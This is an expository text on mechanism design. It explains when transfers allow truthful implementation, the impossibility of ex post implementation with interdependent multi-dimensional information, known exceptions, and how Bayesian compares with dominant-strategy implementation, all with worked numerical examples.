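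Nehama extends the VCG mechanism to agents whose preferences match a quasi-linear function only above a threshold. The function must rank two outcomes correctly unless it gives both a negative value. The planner picks such a function for each agent and runs an affine maximizer with Groves payments. If the payments are low enough to keep every honest agent's value at or above zero, the function correctly ranks the honest outcome against any outcome a lie could produce, so no agent gains by lying.

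The converse resembles Roberts' theorem. Suppose there are at least three alternatives, each quasi-linear function with a lowest value of zero matches exactly one possible type, and no agent pays more than its value for the chosen alternative. Then every truthful mechanism that can choose any of the alternatives has this form.

Nehama also disputes the common explanation that transfers help because money is a shared measure of value. The proofs never add one agent's payment to another's, so the planner could fine one agent in dollars and another in hours of work. The results depend on each agent's preferences separating into a value and a payment, and on the planner being able to vary the payment continuously. A common currency matters only for questions such as whether the budget balances.

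### Values that depend on others' information

Suppose two agents must choose between a safe project worth 0 to both and a risky one. Agent 1 privately knows a number θ_1 between −1 and 1, and agent 2 privately knows θ_2. The risky project is worth θ_1 + θ_2/2 to agent 1 and θ_2 + θ_1/2 to agent 2. Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023), in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, use this example to study what a group can do without money.

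Groves payments fail here because agent 1's report changes the planner's estimate of agent 2's value. If θ_1 is 0.4 and θ_2 is 0.2, the risky project is worth 0.4 to agent 2, so the planner pays agent 1 that amount. If agent 1 reports 1 instead, the estimate rises to 0.7 and agent 1 gains 0.3.

When values depend on others' information, dominance is usually too strong a requirement, because an agent who doubts the others' reports no longer knows what the alternatives are worth. Economists therefore require only an ex post equilibrium, in which reporting truthfully is best for each agent whenever the others also report truthfully.

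Transfers can implement the efficient choice in ex post equilibrium in this example. The risky project has a positive total value when θ_1 + θ_2 is positive. The planner can charge agent 1 −θ_2/2 for the project, which is the project's value to agent 1 when θ_1 = −θ_2, the point where the efficient choice switches. Agent 1's net gain from the project is then θ_1 + θ_2, so it wants the project exactly when the total value is positive. The same formula works for agent 2.

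Feng and colleagues show that without money, only constant rules can be implemented. Suppose θ_1 is −0.2. Agent 2 prefers the risky project whether θ_2 is 0.6 or 0.3, so the rule must choose the same project in both cases, or agent 2 would report whichever value led to the risky one. But agent 1 prefers the risky project only when θ_2 is 0.6. Similar steps link all the regions in which the agents' preferences differ, so the choice can never change. Even dictatorship fails, because a dictator who chose using its own information might regret the choice after learning the other agent's. The result holds whenever the agents' preferences depend on each other's information and differ even slightly.

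### Why several pieces of information are harder

The price in the example works because agent 1 has only one number to report. Now suppose two bidders compete for a painting. Bidder i privately knows its own taste x_i and an estimate c_i, between 0 and 5, of a quality that matters equally to both. The painting is worth x_i + c_i + c_j to bidder i, where c_j is the other bidder's estimate. Bidder 2's taste is 3 and its estimate is 2.

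| Bidder 1's taste and estimate | Worth to bidder 1 | Worth to bidder 2 | Should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 1 | 7.9 | 6 | bidder 1 |
| 1.1 and 5 | 8.1 | 10 | bidder 2 |

Bidder 1's price must be the same in both rows, but it has to be at most 7.9 for the first type to want to win and at least 8.1 for the second type to want to lose. Bidder 1's choice at any price depends only on the sum of its taste and its estimate, while the best choice for the group depends on each separately. The example is a version of one by Eric Maskin. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that the problem persists when the bidders have very little influence on each other's values.

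They also prove a more general result in which an agent has one piece of information about each alternative, and each piece affects everybody's value for that alternative. Suppose raising agent 1's information about a by 1 adds 1 to its own value for a and 2 to the group's total, while raising its information about b by 1 adds 1 to its own value for b and 3 to the group's total. Moving agent 1's information from (1, 0) to (3, 2) leaves its preference for a over b unchanged, but lowers the group's preference for a over b by 2. Payments cannot separate the two types, although the best alternative for the group may differ between them.

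Efficient choice is therefore possible only if an agent trades off its pieces of information at the same rate as the group does. This condition holds with private values and in some symmetric cases, but almost any small change in the parameters breaks it. When it fails and the agents' information is independent, efficient choice is impossible even if honesty only has to be best on average.

### Only constant rules

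*The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) proves that when agents have multi-dimensional information and values depend on others' information, then for generic valuation functions (all but exceptional ones), the only deterministic rules that transfers can implement in an ex post equilibrium are constant. A planner who gives up on maximizing total value therefore still cannot implement a useful deterministic rule.

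Suppose there are two agents and two alternatives and the rule is not constant, so that a border separates the profiles at which it picks a from those at which it picks b. On the border, each agent must be indifferent at its own prices. If agent 2's information is fixed and agent 1's varies along the border, agent 1's prices do not change, so the border must follow one of agent 1's indifference curves. Agent 2 must stay indifferent along the same curve. Agent 2's prices may adjust to agent 1's information but not to its own. When agent 2's information changes, agent 1's indifference curves generally tilt, yet the same price adjustment must keep agent 2 indifferent along all of them. This constraint would not arise if agent 1's information were a single number, because there would be no curve along which agent 2 had to stay indifferent.

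*Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation* (2006), a note by the same four economists, considers the auction of a painting in which bidder i's value is p_i + c_i c_j, with each p and c between 0 and 1. For bidder 1, a unit of c_1 is worth c_2 units of p_1. Bidder 2's value rises with c_1 at the rate c_2 but does not depend on p_1. To give bidder 2 the same trade-off between c_1 and p_1 for every c_2, bidder 2's price would have to fall by 1 for each unit that p_1 rises. But then a rise in p_1 would make both bidders keener to win, when it should move the painting only towards bidder 1. So if one of the two bidders must always get the painting, no rule that responds to their information can be implemented ex post.

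### Ways around the impossibility

Some exceptions to the theorem matter in practice. If a bidder's value is the sum of a part that depends on its own information and a part that depends on the others', the planner can add the second part to the bidder's price. In the auction with tastes and estimates, the seller can give the painting to the bidder with the higher x_i + c_i and charge it the rival's x_j + c_j plus c_j. Suppose bidder 2 has taste 3 and estimate 2. If bidder 1 has taste 5 and estimate 1, it wins, pays 5 + 2 = 7 and gains 1. Honest reporting is an ex post equilibrium, but the painting sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less. Bidder 1 would also win at a price of 7 with taste 1 and estimate 5, even though bidder 2 has the higher taste.

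*Ex post implementation in environments with private goods* (Bikhchandani 2006) gives an exception that does not need such separable values. The theorem assumes that, for any two outcomes, at least two agents care which one occurs. If the seller may keep the painting, only bidder 1 cares whether bidder 1 or nobody gets it. The seller can then leave the painting unsold at profiles between those where bidder 1 wins and those where bidder 2 wins, so the two sets of profiles share no border.

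In the auction with values p_i + c_i c_j, this means charging each bidder what the painting would be worth to its rival if the bidder's own c were 1. If bidder 2 has p = 0.3 and c = 0.4, bidder 1's price is 0.7. A bidder 1 with p = 0.6 and c = 0.5 values the painting at 0.8 and buys it. With p = 0.4 instead, it would value the painting at 0.6 and decline. Bidder 2 would then value it at 0.5 and face a price of 0.9, so nobody would get it. The two bidders never both buy, because a bidder buys only if its p is higher than its rival's. Bikhchandani's construction covers any number of bidders, provided a bidder's own information affects its value at least as much as it affects the others'. It does not help with public decisions, where everybody cares about every alternative.

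Claudio Mezzetti's 2004 proposal covers public decisions. The planner chooses an alternative based on the agents' first reports, waits until they learn what it is worth to them, and then pays each agent the total value that the others report having received. An agent's first report does not affect how the planner measures the others' values, so each agent wants the choice that is best for the group. The method requires agents to learn their values before payments are final. It also relies on them telling the truth in the second round, when their reports affect only other people's payments and they gain nothing from either honesty or lying.

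A planner can also settle for a condition weaker than ex post equilibrium. With values p_i + c_i c_j, a second-price auction has an equilibrium in which neither bidder regrets its bid after seeing the other's. But a bid does not reveal both p and c, and a bidder who learned the other's p and c might well regret its bid.

### Honesty that is best only on average

Even with private values, a planner might require only that honesty be each person's best choice on average when the others are honest, as in the budget-balancing mechanisms of 1979. Economists call this Bayesian implementation. *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, 2012) proves that this weaker requirement often gains the planner nothing. If types are one-dimensional, independent and private, and utility is linear in them, then every Bayesian mechanism has a dominant-strategy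 counterpart that gives every type the same average utility and the group the same average total utility.

The two mechanisms may make different choices. Suppose two bidders' values for a painting are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller gives it to the higher bidder unless the values differ by more than 0.5. A bidder with a value of 0.9 whose rival has 0.2 gets nothing but would win by reporting 0.6, so honest reporting cannot be a dominant strategy. Honest reporting can still be best on average, because a bidder's overall chance of winning rises with its value up to 0.5 and is constant above that. The seller can give bidders the same average chances of winning in dominant strategies by giving each bidder that chance whatever the other reports.

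The equivalence can fail when types are multi-dimensional. Gershkov and colleagues consider an auction that always sells two identical units to two bidders. Each bidder's values for a first and a second unit are equally likely to be (1, 1), (2, 1) or (5, 3). The highest expected revenue from a symmetric mechanism is 191/45, or about 4.24, if truth-telling only has to be optimal on average over the other bidder's values, and 38/9, or about 4.22, if it has to be a dominant strategy.

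The mechanism with the higher revenue violates weak monotonicity against one type of rival. If the rival's values are (1, 1), a bidder with values (1, 1) gets both units with probability 0.5, but a bidder with values (2, 1), who values the pair more, gets them with probability only 0.45. The (2, 1) bidder does better against another (2, 1) bidder, when it gets one unit for certain, and this makes truthful reporting worthwhile on average.

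*On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Goeree and Kushnir, 2011) gives an example with a wider gap, even though the choices are the same. The values are (1, 1), (2, 0) or (3, 0). The seller raises 28/9, about 3.11, when honesty has to be best only on average over the rival's types, but 3 when it has to be a dominant strategy. The entire difference comes from payments, which must deter lies against each type of rival separately to make honesty dominant.

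Weaker incentive requirements also help when values depend on others' information. In another example from Gershkov and colleagues, an object is worth x_i + 2x_j to bidder i, and each signal x is equally likely to be 1 or 10. Giving the object to the bidder with the lower signal would yield the highest average value, 18.75, but no truthful mechanism achieves this. The best mechanism that is truthful on average yields 16.875, while the best ex post equilibrium, which gives the object to a random bidder, yields 16.5.

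The gain is less than 4% in each of these examples, and it depends on everyone holding the same correct beliefs about how likely each type is. A bidder with values (2, 1) who is sure that its rival's values are (1, 1) could do better by lying in the auction that raises 4.24.
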